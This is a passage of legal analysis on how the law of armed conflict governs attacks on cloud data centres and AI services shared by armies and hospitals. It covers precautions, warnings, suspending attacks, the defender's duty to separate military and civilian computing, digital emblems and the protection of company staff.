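On these facts, the enemy should wait for access to the army's account if waiting is feasible. If an offensive begins tomorrow, it is not, and the shutdown is probably the least harmful method that would work, though it would still have to pass the proportionality test. Corrupting the shared model is hard to defend in either case, because a shutdown is more certain to produce a military gain and hospitals at least know that they have lost the service.

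### Whether hackers must go before bombs

Lawyers disagree about how far a force with cyber weapons must use them instead of explosives. Klonowska and Schmitt write in Just Security that under the ICRC view an attacker must consider more precise means, which could include a cyber operation against particular servers if feasible.

Biggio and Kastelic reach a similar result through Article 57(3), which covers a choice between several military objectives. If data is an object, the building and the military data inside it are separate objectives. When destroying either would bring a similar advantage, the attacker may have to choose a cyber operation that affects only the data. A state that denies that data is an object does not face that choice, but it must still use the least harmful feasible means against the building.

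Moffett and Travers go further in Opinio Juris, citing Rule 112 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* for the view that a cyber attack on a mostly civilian data centre is indiscriminate if a more focused cyber weapon could have reached the military servers. They add that bombs cannot hit only the military servers unless those servers stand apart from the rest. Taken to its conclusion, this argument would rule out almost any missile strike on a shared data centre. The majority view, under which the whole building is one lawful target, does not go that far.

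Under the whole-object view, an attacker need not look for other weapons or tactics just to spare civilian servers inside the building, but it must still do so to spare patients who would die from the outage. Where hospitals depend on a service, the attacker will usually have to make the same search for alternatives under both views. The views differ when the other tenants are shops or games companies.

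Commanders can have good reasons not to use hackers first, the simplest being that they have no access to the target's systems. Article 57 requires feasible precautions and does not oblige a state to build a cyber force. The hypothetical attacker would need weeks to carry out a cyber operation, and its cyber unit might still fail.

Access can also be unreliable. In April 2022, malware called Industroyer2 was close to cutting power to about two million people in Ukraine when defenders detected it. The attack on Viasat's modems succeeded and cut off civilians across Europe, but Zavorotko cites Ukrainian officials who say it had no tactical impact because the army was ready to switch to other networks. As NotPetya showed, malware does not always do less harm to civilians than conventional weapons, so a planner may have to bomb a remote military site rather than release a worm that might spread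 beyond its target.

The most difficult reply to answer is that the access is worth saving for later. A provider that discovers an intrusion will close the gap, so the attacker may be able to use it only once. The attacker might prefer to keep reading the army's messages, or to hold the access back for a larger offensive. The definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, so this reason counts. But an attacker can always imagine some future use, and if a vague one were enough, the duty would never apply. A planner should have to name the use and weigh it against the lives that using the access now would save. Early warning of missile strikes on the planner's own cities would be a strong reason to save it.

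Armed forces have had a similar argument about precision-guided bombs. They generally hold that owning such bombs does not oblige them to use one in every strike, though using one may be the only lawful choice in a crowded city.

Fault also depends on who knew about the access. The air force may fly the drones while an intelligence agency has access to the provider's network and tells nobody. IIHL (2021), a roundtable paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, applies the duty to whoever has the authority and practical ability to take a precaution. It rejects some states' position that certain precautions bind only commanders above a given rank. On that approach, a drone crew that has never heard of the access is not at fault, but a headquarters that commands both units and never asks what access the hackers have probably is.

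This has some bearing on Ukraine's strikes on Yandex. According to Georgia Tech, Ukrainian hackers have destroyed data in a data centre affiliated with the Russian military, so Ukraine has used hacking as an alternative before. It is unknown whether Ukraine had any access to Yandex in October 2026, and anyone investigating the strikes should ask.

### Timing and other targets

A night strike on a data centre puts fewer technicians at risk, but night can be the worst time for an outage because hospitals then have the fewest staff to work by hand. The hour of a missile strike matters less for patients, since the service may be down for months. For a six-hour shutdown, the hour could matter more than any other decision the planner makes.

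The attacker's other operations that day also matter, because hospitals that lose their AI service fall back on telephones, paper and neighbouring hospitals, all of which work badly in a blackout. In October 2022 Russian hackers tripped circuit breakers at a Ukrainian grid operator during one of the largest waves of missile strikes. Zavorotko argues that the cyberattack added too little military advantage to justify the added civilian harm. Attacking a data centre and power stations on the same night is likely to draw the same objection.

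The attacker can also consider a different target. The invented army's intelligence staff need a link from their headquarters to the cloud. Destroying the headquarters or its communications equipment might stop their work as effectively as attacking the region, without affecting a hospital's account. If the two targets offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the headquarters, unless it stands among homes and a strike there would endanger more civilians. If an army has its own cloud region, that region is an even clearer alternative.

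The word "similar" is open to interpretation. The staff might move to another office within a day, while the adapted model would take longer to replace. A planner who relies on such a difference should be able to estimate how long each strike would stop the work.

### What an effective warning would contain

Even before the Protocol, the Hague Regulations of 1907 required attackers to give a warning before most bombardments, though in 1971 most of the experts the ICRC consulted felt the rule had fallen into disuse. Lawyers now widely accept the duty to warn as customary law. The attacker must give effective advance warning "unless circumstances do not permit". The Cyber Law Toolkit treats this exception as a different standard from feasibility.

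How detailed a warning must be depends on the context. The Lieber Institute's *Civilian Evacuations and the Law of Armed Conflict* quotes the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein's remark that it is not easy to say how specific and direct an effective warning must be. Most of this debate concerns people who need to leave a place. A hospital that uses a cloud region may be hundreds of kilometres from it and instead needs to know which service will fail, when, and for how long.

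With a day's notice, a hospital that already has failover could test it. One without failover could print drug charts and patient lists, call in extra staff and perhaps copy its records abroad, but it probably could not connect its records program to a new AI model. The attacker does not need to know which hospitals use the service, because it can warn the provider, which can write to every customer at once.

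A warning from the provider to its customers would also reach the army. The army's intelligence staff could then copy their adapted model to another region within hours, and the attack would gain almost nothing. When an attack depends on surprise, the attacker can argue convincingly that circumstances do not permit a precise warning.

A general warning would reveal less than a specific one. The attacker could announce weeks in advance that it regards a named cloud region as serving the enemy's forces, and urge hospitals to arrange an alternative. The enemy's army might act on the warning too, but it already knows that it is a potential target. Such a warning would not release the attacker from its other duties, and hospitals that cannot move or do not believe the warning keep their protection.

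### Iran's lists as warnings

Iran published two sets of threats against technology companies in March 2026, but both came after the drone strikes of 1 March, so neither could have served as a warning for those strikes.

The Tasnim news agency's list of 11 March named about 30 sites, so people there knew that Iran might consider the buildings targets, but it gave no date for any attack. SMEX quotes the agency as saying that the scope of Iran's legitimate targets was expanding, which reads more like a claim about who may be attacked than advice to civilians.

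The Revolutionary Guard's threat at the end of the month was more precise in some ways. According to TechRepublic's *Iran Threatens to Attack Apple, Google, and Other US Tech Firms*, it named 18 companies and set a time of 8 pm in Tehran on 1 April. It told employees to leave their workplaces at once and nearby residents to stay at least a kilometre away. This was probably specific enough for people in those offices to act on.

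The warning did not identify any buildings. It threatened the companies with "the destruction of their relevant units", which could mean a data centre, a sales office or a warehouse. Reporters also disagreed about the kind of attack. TechCentral.ie's *Iran threatens cyberattacks on 18 American tech giants* (2026) describes a threat of hacking, but the advice to stay a kilometre away makes sense only for explosions.

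The list also did not reliably predict which companies would be attacked. TechCentral.ie gives 17 of the names and Georgia Tech's account adds Meta, for a total of 18. Amazon is not among them, but the Financial Times reported that a drone hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, the day of the deadline. On 2 April Iranian state media claimed an attack on a Dubai data centre belonging to Oracle, which was on the list.

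Neither list gave hospitals and other customers an effective warning. As reported, neither identified which cloud region would fail or included advice on what to do about it. Iran could reply that after 11 March any sensible customer of an American cloud company in the Gulf knew of the danger. That argument has some merit, but customers got more practical help from Amazon's advice to move their work elsewhere.

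The Guard's statement also threatened retaliation, promising destruction "in exchange for every assassination in Iran". A better warning would not have fixed this problem, because notice does not turn a civilian office into a military objective. Such a threat may itself be unlawful if its main purpose is to frighten civilians, because IHL prohibits threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

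### Stopping an attack

An attacker must call off or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is civilian or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. IIHL describes precautions as a continuous duty that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes continues during it. An attacker can reconsider a missile strike only until impact, but it could reconsider a 72-hour shutdown at any point during the three days.

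Suppose the hypothetical enemy shuts the region down and 40 hospitals switch abroad, as it expected. Twelve hours later the foreign region runs out of spare chips, leaving all 60 hospitals without the service. On the lower estimate, expected deaths over the full 72 hours rise from six to 16, of which 15 are still to come. The enemy has to weigh the attack again. It makes sense to compare the harm still to come with the advantage still to be gained, because stopping cannot undo the harm of the first 12 hours.

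The military advantage can change just as quickly. If the attacker learns that the intelligence staff had a hidden copy and resumed work within six hours, the remaining 66 hours of the outage bring no further advantage, and the attacker should restore the service at once.

The cyber unit can suspend the attack only if it has prepared to do so. It needs a tested way to restore the servers, and it must either keep its access or be ready to give the provider the key. Someone also has to watch for signs of harm, such as hospitals turning ambulances away. If a program wipes data and spreads by itself, as NotPetya did, its makers cannot suspend the attack.

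After a missile strike, the attacker has the same duty before the next one. When Ukraine's drones reached Yandex's Vladimir site on 11 October, the failures that followed the strikes on Sasovo and Kaluga were already public knowledge, and Ukraine's planners had had two days since the Kaluga strike to reconsider. They have published nothing that indicates whether they did.

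## What the defender and the provider must do

Whether an attacker can spare hospitals depends partly on choices the defender made earlier. In the imagined region, the attacker needs weeks to find a way into the army's account because the army and the 60 hospitals share an interface and servers. If the army had rented its own building, the attacker could bomb it without cutting off any hospitals.

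### How far the duty goes

Article 58 requires each warring party to keep military objectives away from the civilians under its control and to take "the other necessary precautions". Distance does little to protect users of a cloud service, because a hospital 300 kilometres from a data centre still loses its records program if the data centre burns down. The open-ended duty to take other precautions therefore matters more for these services. Customary Rule 22 contains a similar general duty. According to Just Security, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* interprets it as requiring states to separate, compartmentalise or otherwise shield civilian data and systems.

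The treaty may go further than the customary rule, because Article 58(c) refers to "the dangers resulting from military operations" while Rule 22 concerns "the effects of attacks". Under the treaty, a state that does not regard a cyber shutdown as an attack might still have to protect its hospitals from the shutdown. The article's title mentions only attacks, which counts against that reading.

These duties apply only "to the maximum extent feasible". Quéguiner's *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) recounts a dispute over the word "feasible". When Britain signed the Protocol, it said that feasibility depended on all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. This seemed to let armies put their own interests first, and Britain added humanitarian considerations to its statement when it ratified. The dispute was about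 attackers' duties, but Article 58 uses the same word. An army that shares servers with hospitals for convenience must therefore also consider the danger to patients.

### Before the war starts

Article 58 addresses "the Parties to the conflict", which could be read literally to mean that the duty begins only when war does. That would be too late for most decisions about cloud computing. According to CSIS, data can be moved fairly easily but data centres cannot. In October 2026, Klonowska and Schmitt's *Data Centers at War* argued that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war.

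Gabija Grigaitė, writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog in August 2026, makes the same argument about a military training area that Lithuania plans near its borders with Poland and Belarus. The armed forces compared seven sites and chose one with twelve residential buildings and one commercial building. But the government's explanatory note gave neither the number of people living around the site nor its distance from power, water or medical facilities. Grigaitė accepts that IHL sets no minimum distance and does not directly regulate planning. She thinks its preventive purpose still requires states to consider these facts.

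The people at risk around a data centre include its tenants, wherever they live. A defence ministry that signs a cloud contract without asking who else uses the buildings overlooks the same kind of information that Lithuania's note left out.

One objection is that a state at peace cannot know which buildings its army will need, and could spend heavily preparing for a war that never comes. This objection is stronger against moving existing data centres than against writing a condition into a new contract, because the ministry has to choose a supplier anyway and has time to compare offers. Once the war has started, the only practicable step may be to help hospitals copy their records elsewhere.

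### Separating military and civilian computing

The March analysis in Just Security describes three ways to separate the two.

The safest course is for the army to stay out of data centres that serve civilians. South Korea did this by building its Defense Integrated Data Center for sensitive documents and operational plans. When North Korea hacked the centre in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. This is only limited evidence for separation, because the hackers were after documents, and stealing them might not have disrupted other tenants' services on a shared site either. The benefit of separation would be much clearer in a bombing.

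An army that needs a commercial provider can ask it for physically separate facilities. Amazon supplies the US Department of Defense with modular data centres, self-contained units that the military can take to places with little infrastructure. Klonowska and Schmitt did not know whether Amazon had isolated any military work in this way in the Emirates or Bahrain.

Where separation is impossible, the army can at least avoid sharing data centres with the most critical civilian users, for example by running its software only in centres that hold no health or banking data. A missile might then cut off games companies and online shops, but not emergency departments. The provider would have to know which tenants are critical and keep them out of those data centres when it moves work around to balance demand.

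Separate accounts on shared servers protect civilians much less than separate servers do. In *Vilken server får jag bekämpa?* ("Which server may I attack?"), Sävland (2026), a Swedish army captain, presents a scenario in which a brigade finds a digital service that turns sensor data into targeting advice for the enemy. The service runs in a commercial cloud that also carries civilian services and moves calculations between machines, so the staff cannot tell whether their target is one server, several or the whole data centre. A defender could make the target clearer by requiring the provider to keep military work on fixed machines.

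| Arrangement | If a missile hits the army's building | If hackers attack the army's systems |
|---|---|---|
| The army has its own data centre | Civilian services continue | Civilian services continue unless the networks connect |
| The army rents a separate commercial building | Civilian services continue unless they share power or cables | Civilian services probably continue if the control software is separate too |
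| The army shares only with less critical tenants | Shops and games companies lose service | Hospitals and banks are probably safe |
| The army has only a separate account | Everyone in the building loses service | Civilians keep service only if the hackers single out the account |

Separating military from civilian work can make a service less resilient to accidents. Suppose each of the three buildings in the imagined region can handle 100 units of work, and civilians need 180 units and the army 20. If they share all three buildings, the region can lose one and still serve everyone. If the army takes a building for itself, civilians have only two, and a fire in one would leave 80 units of civilian work without chips to run on. A small fourth building for the army would avoid this, but someone would have to pay for it.

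### What armies say it would cost

Israel argues that the large technology companies give it advanced chips and storage that state-owned data centres could not provide. That is a serious argument against relying entirely on government facilities, especially for a small country. It is much weaker against renting a separate building from the same company, since that building could have the same chips and models. American providers reserve regions for the Pentagon, so this is possible for a very large customer.

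A smaller army may not have the bargaining power to get its own region. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Mayer Brown, a firm that works with technology companies, write in *In the Line of Fire* that many of these companies cannot yet separate military work from civilian services. When a government customer buys an ordinary commercial product, the provider may be able to tell the two apart only at the level of the individual user. They suggest labelling military workloads as a first step. Labels would help a provider move the army's work later, but would not protect a neighbouring server from a fire.

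What counts as feasible should differ between armies. A rich state with years to plan and a choice of suppliers would struggle to justify putting its targeting software in the same building as hospital records, but a country that moves its army's software to the nearest working cloud in the first week of an invasion has a much better excuse.

### One model for soldiers and doctors

An army can stop sharing an AI model with civilians more easily than it can stop sharing the chips that run it. A provider can copy a model's weights at little cost, whereas an army cannot copy a bridge it relies on. The intelligence staff and the hospitals could therefore use copies of the same model in different buildings, and military use of one copy would not make the other a target. The chips are harder to duplicate because they are expensive and often scarce.

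An army can also take a model whose developer publishes the weights and run it on its own machines. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists two examples, Defense Llama from the American company Scale AI and ChatBIT from Chinese military researchers. Both build on models that Meta published for general use. Published models may be less capable than the best commercial ones, so an army would have to weigh any lost capability against the safety of civilian tenants.

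The same researchers say that civilian and military uses of modern AI are unusually close. This makes it hard for a provider to sort requests by content, since translating a patient's letter looks much like translating an intercepted message. Sorting by customer is more reliable, as long as armies buy under their own names.

Even if the army and the hospitals use separate servers, an enemy that corrupts the developer's master copy of the model could spread the fault to both through the next update. Hospitals would be safer if they tested each update before using it and kept the previous version.

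The defending army could also harm hospitals even if no one attacks the service. Its demand for computing may jump at the start of an offensive, and if it has priority on shared chips, the hospitals' requests will have to wait. A government can prevent this by reserving capacity for hospitals in its contract with the provider.

### Keeping data abroad

Ukraine barred government bodies from storing data in public clouds until a week before the 2022 invasion, according to Microsoft. Parliament then changed the law, and the government moved important systems abroad. Yandex could not do the same in October 2026, because Russian law requires data to stay in Russia.

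The Russian rule is hard to reconcile with Article 58 if it prevents hospitals from keeping an emergency copy that would be easy to make. Russia could reply that a foreign government might seize the data or cut off access to it, which is a reasonable fear for a country under heavy sanctions. But Russia could have required backups at several distant sites within its own territory.

The risk of occupation is another reason to move some records abroad. A warring party could use a state's databases to find people of a particular ethnicity or to persecute those it suspects of supporting its opponents (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Keeping the only copy abroad would make that harder, but a hospital would then depend on international cables, so it also needs some records it can read offline.

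Some governments are considering dispersal as another form of protection. The blog post *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures* discusses a Rest of World article on "data embassies", sites abroad where a state keeps its own data, and on replacing giant data centres with smaller, scattered ones. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) also recommends spreading data centres geographically and treating them as critical infrastructure. Dispersal protects civilians best when military work stays in a few known places, because a provider that spreads this work across all the small sites may turn each of them into a military objective.

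### What hospitals can prepare

Hospitals can reduce the harm without waiting for the army to move. In the imagined region, the 20 hospitals without failover could copy their records and adapted models to another region and test the switch. They could also connect their records program to a second company's model in a different cloud, and keep a small model on an on-site computer to check prescriptions. Staff would still need regular practice with paper forms, because a hospital may lose its network as well.

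A government that takes Article 58 seriously would pay for some of these precautions or require them by law. Small hospitals are the least likely to have the money, and they cannot find out for themselves whether an army uses the same servers.

When hospitals are better prepared for an outage, an attack on a service they share with an army is expected to cause fewer deaths, so an enemy can more easily justify it. The army might therefore see an advantage in leaving hospitals unprepared. If it did so deliberately to deter an attack, it would be using patients as shields.

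### Marking medical systems

The red cross on a hospital roof shows pilots that the law protects the building. The ICRC wants an equivalent for computers, called the digital emblem. Hickey and colleagues describe a machine-readable marker, secured by cryptography, that would be placed on the digital systems of hospitals and certain humanitarian organisations. A military hacker who reached a marked system could check that the marker was genuine and leave. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, chartered a working group on digital emblems in July 2025, and the project announced a prototype deployment in July 2026.

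The emblem would only make existing protection visible. An attacker who ignores the law could use it to find targets, and so might criminals, since hospitals under pressure sometimes pay ransoms. An army could also put the marker on its own systems, as armies have misused the physical emblem. Cryptography can verify who issued a marker, but not what a server is doing today.

The emblem would be of limited use in a shared cloud, and Hickey and colleagues note that it may not solve the problem of dual-use infrastructure. A server shared by hospitals and an army is not a medical unit and should not carry the emblem, but a hospital's own storage or its adapted model might. A drone crew would not see the emblem, but planners could still learn from it. An enemy that scanned the region and found 60 marked hospital systems could no longer claim to have no idea how many hospitals would lose service.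 Many hospitals will not have the emblem, so an unmarked system could still be medical.

### What companies owe

IHL binds the parties to a conflict, and a cloud company does not become a party merely by having a military customer. Its employees can be prosecuted if they commit war crimes, but the duty to take passive precautions falls on states. A state can assign this work to companies through laws and contracts. UNIDIR says it remains unclear whether the state that hosts a data centre, the state that uses it or the provider should pay for protection and carry it out. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are developing voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI.

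The gap in protection is widest when an army uses a data centre in a country that is not at war. If a Dutch hospital shares servers with a foreign army, neither the army's state nor the Netherlands clearly owes it passive precautions, because the hospital is not under that army's control and the Netherlands is not a party to the conflict. The hospital's best legal argument is probably the broader duty of constant care in military operations, which is not limited to civilians and objects under a party's control.

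Hickey and colleagues advise companies, in their own interest, to tell potential attackers which facilities are civilian and what harm an attack would do, because attackers must take such information into account. This advice fits the purpose of the defender's duties. *Taking Care Against the Computer* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2021) explains that, somewhat counterintuitively, these duties are meant to make it easier for an enemy to identify lawful targets. An army may object, because a provider that names two of its three buildings as civilian has practically identified the third as military. The defending state then has to decide whether keeping the military building secret is worth the risk to everyone else in the buildings.

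Microsoft's withdrawal of services from Unit 8200 is the best-known case of a provider separating itself from a military customer. Its president announced on 25 September 2025 that the company had disabled specific services for the Israeli military (Katsoni 2026, *When Data Retention Kills Civilians*). Microsoft acted because of reports that intercepted calls were being stored, not to protect other tenants, but removing that work would also have reduced any danger to Dutch customers on the same site.

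A company's power to withdraw has limits. An army that loses one supplier can move its data to another, and Israel, for example, also relied on Amazon. Some US government contracts require companies to keep performing essential services in a crisis, so a provider may not be free to leave once the fighting starts. A provider can negotiate the separation of military and civilian systems much more easily before it signs a contract.

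### Whether staff become targets

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's test, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm a warring party's military operations, kill or injure protected people, or damage protected objects. The act must also cause that harm directly, and its specific purpose must be to support one side against the other.

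A technician who replaces failed servers in a shared data centre is not directly participating in hostilities, even if the army uses some of the machines. The *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed that general maintenance of computer equipment is not direct participation. Nor is improving a language model for all its customers, because any military harm is several steps removed from the engineer's work. An engineer who adjusts an army's model during an operation so that it can pick out that night's targets comes much closer to direct participation. Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive enemy may argue that refining any AI model that identifies military targets qualifies.

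Staff who keep their civilian protection can still die when an enemy bombs the building they work in. UNIDIR expects that armies may increasingly want civilian engineers near the front line to keep equipment running, which would expose them further. CSIS doubts that Iran or Russia would respect the distinction between civilian staff and combatants. Companies therefore have good reason to tell staff which buildings are used for military work, and to let them refuse to work there.

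### When the defender fails

If the army in the imagined region could easily have rented a separate building but did not, it has probably broken Article 58. The enemy must still count the patients who would die, just as it keeps its duties under Article 51(8) towards civilians whom its opponent uses as shields.

The attacker also cannot blame civilians for staying after a warning. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel's justice minister reportedly said that anyone who stayed in the south after warnings to leave could be considered a Hezbollah supporter. Quéguiner calls this legally untenable. Nor can the attacker blame hospitals that kept using Amazon's cloud regions in the Gulf after the company advised customers to move.

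The defender's breach does not make the army's computing immune from attack. Quéguiner argues that if shielding a target made attacking it unlawful, defenders would benefit from breaking the law and would do so more often.

Some lawyers think a defender's misconduct should affect the proportionality assessment. Britain's 2004 military manual treats a defender's decision to place military objectives among civilians as a factor in the attacker's favour. The first edition of the US Law of War Manual, in 2015, went further and said that harm to human shields would not make an attack disproportionate, but the Pentagon revised that passage the next year. The strongest argument for taking misconduct into account is that ignoring it gives armies an incentive to shelter among civilians, a concern Schmitt shares.

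The treaty's text provides no discount on civilian deaths when the defending army has failed to separate its computing. If the attacker could halve the weight of each death for that reason, 36 expected deaths would count as 18, and patients would lose protection because of a decision they knew nothing about. The attacker would also be judging its enemy's conduct in the middle of a war, with a strong incentive to find fault.

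A defender's failure to separate military from civilian computing can still affect the result by limiting what the attacker can do. If the army's work runs on the same chips as the hospitals' and nothing distinguishes the accounts, a cyber unit cannot confine its operation to the army. The attacker may then have no less harmful method available, and Article 57 does not require the impossible, but the proportionality rule still applies.

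Punishing the defender would address the incentive to mix military and civilian systems without putting patients at greater risk. The ICC's Statute makes it a crime to use civilians as shields, so a commander who moved targeting software onto a hospital's servers to deter an attack could face prosecution. The Statute does not criminalize carelessly failing to separate military and civilian systems, and some lawyers have proposed criminal liability for defenders who neglect feasible precautions. Such liability would be hard to enforce, because prosecutors would have to show what separation was practicable at the time, and much of the evidence would be in confidential contracts between armies and cloud companies.
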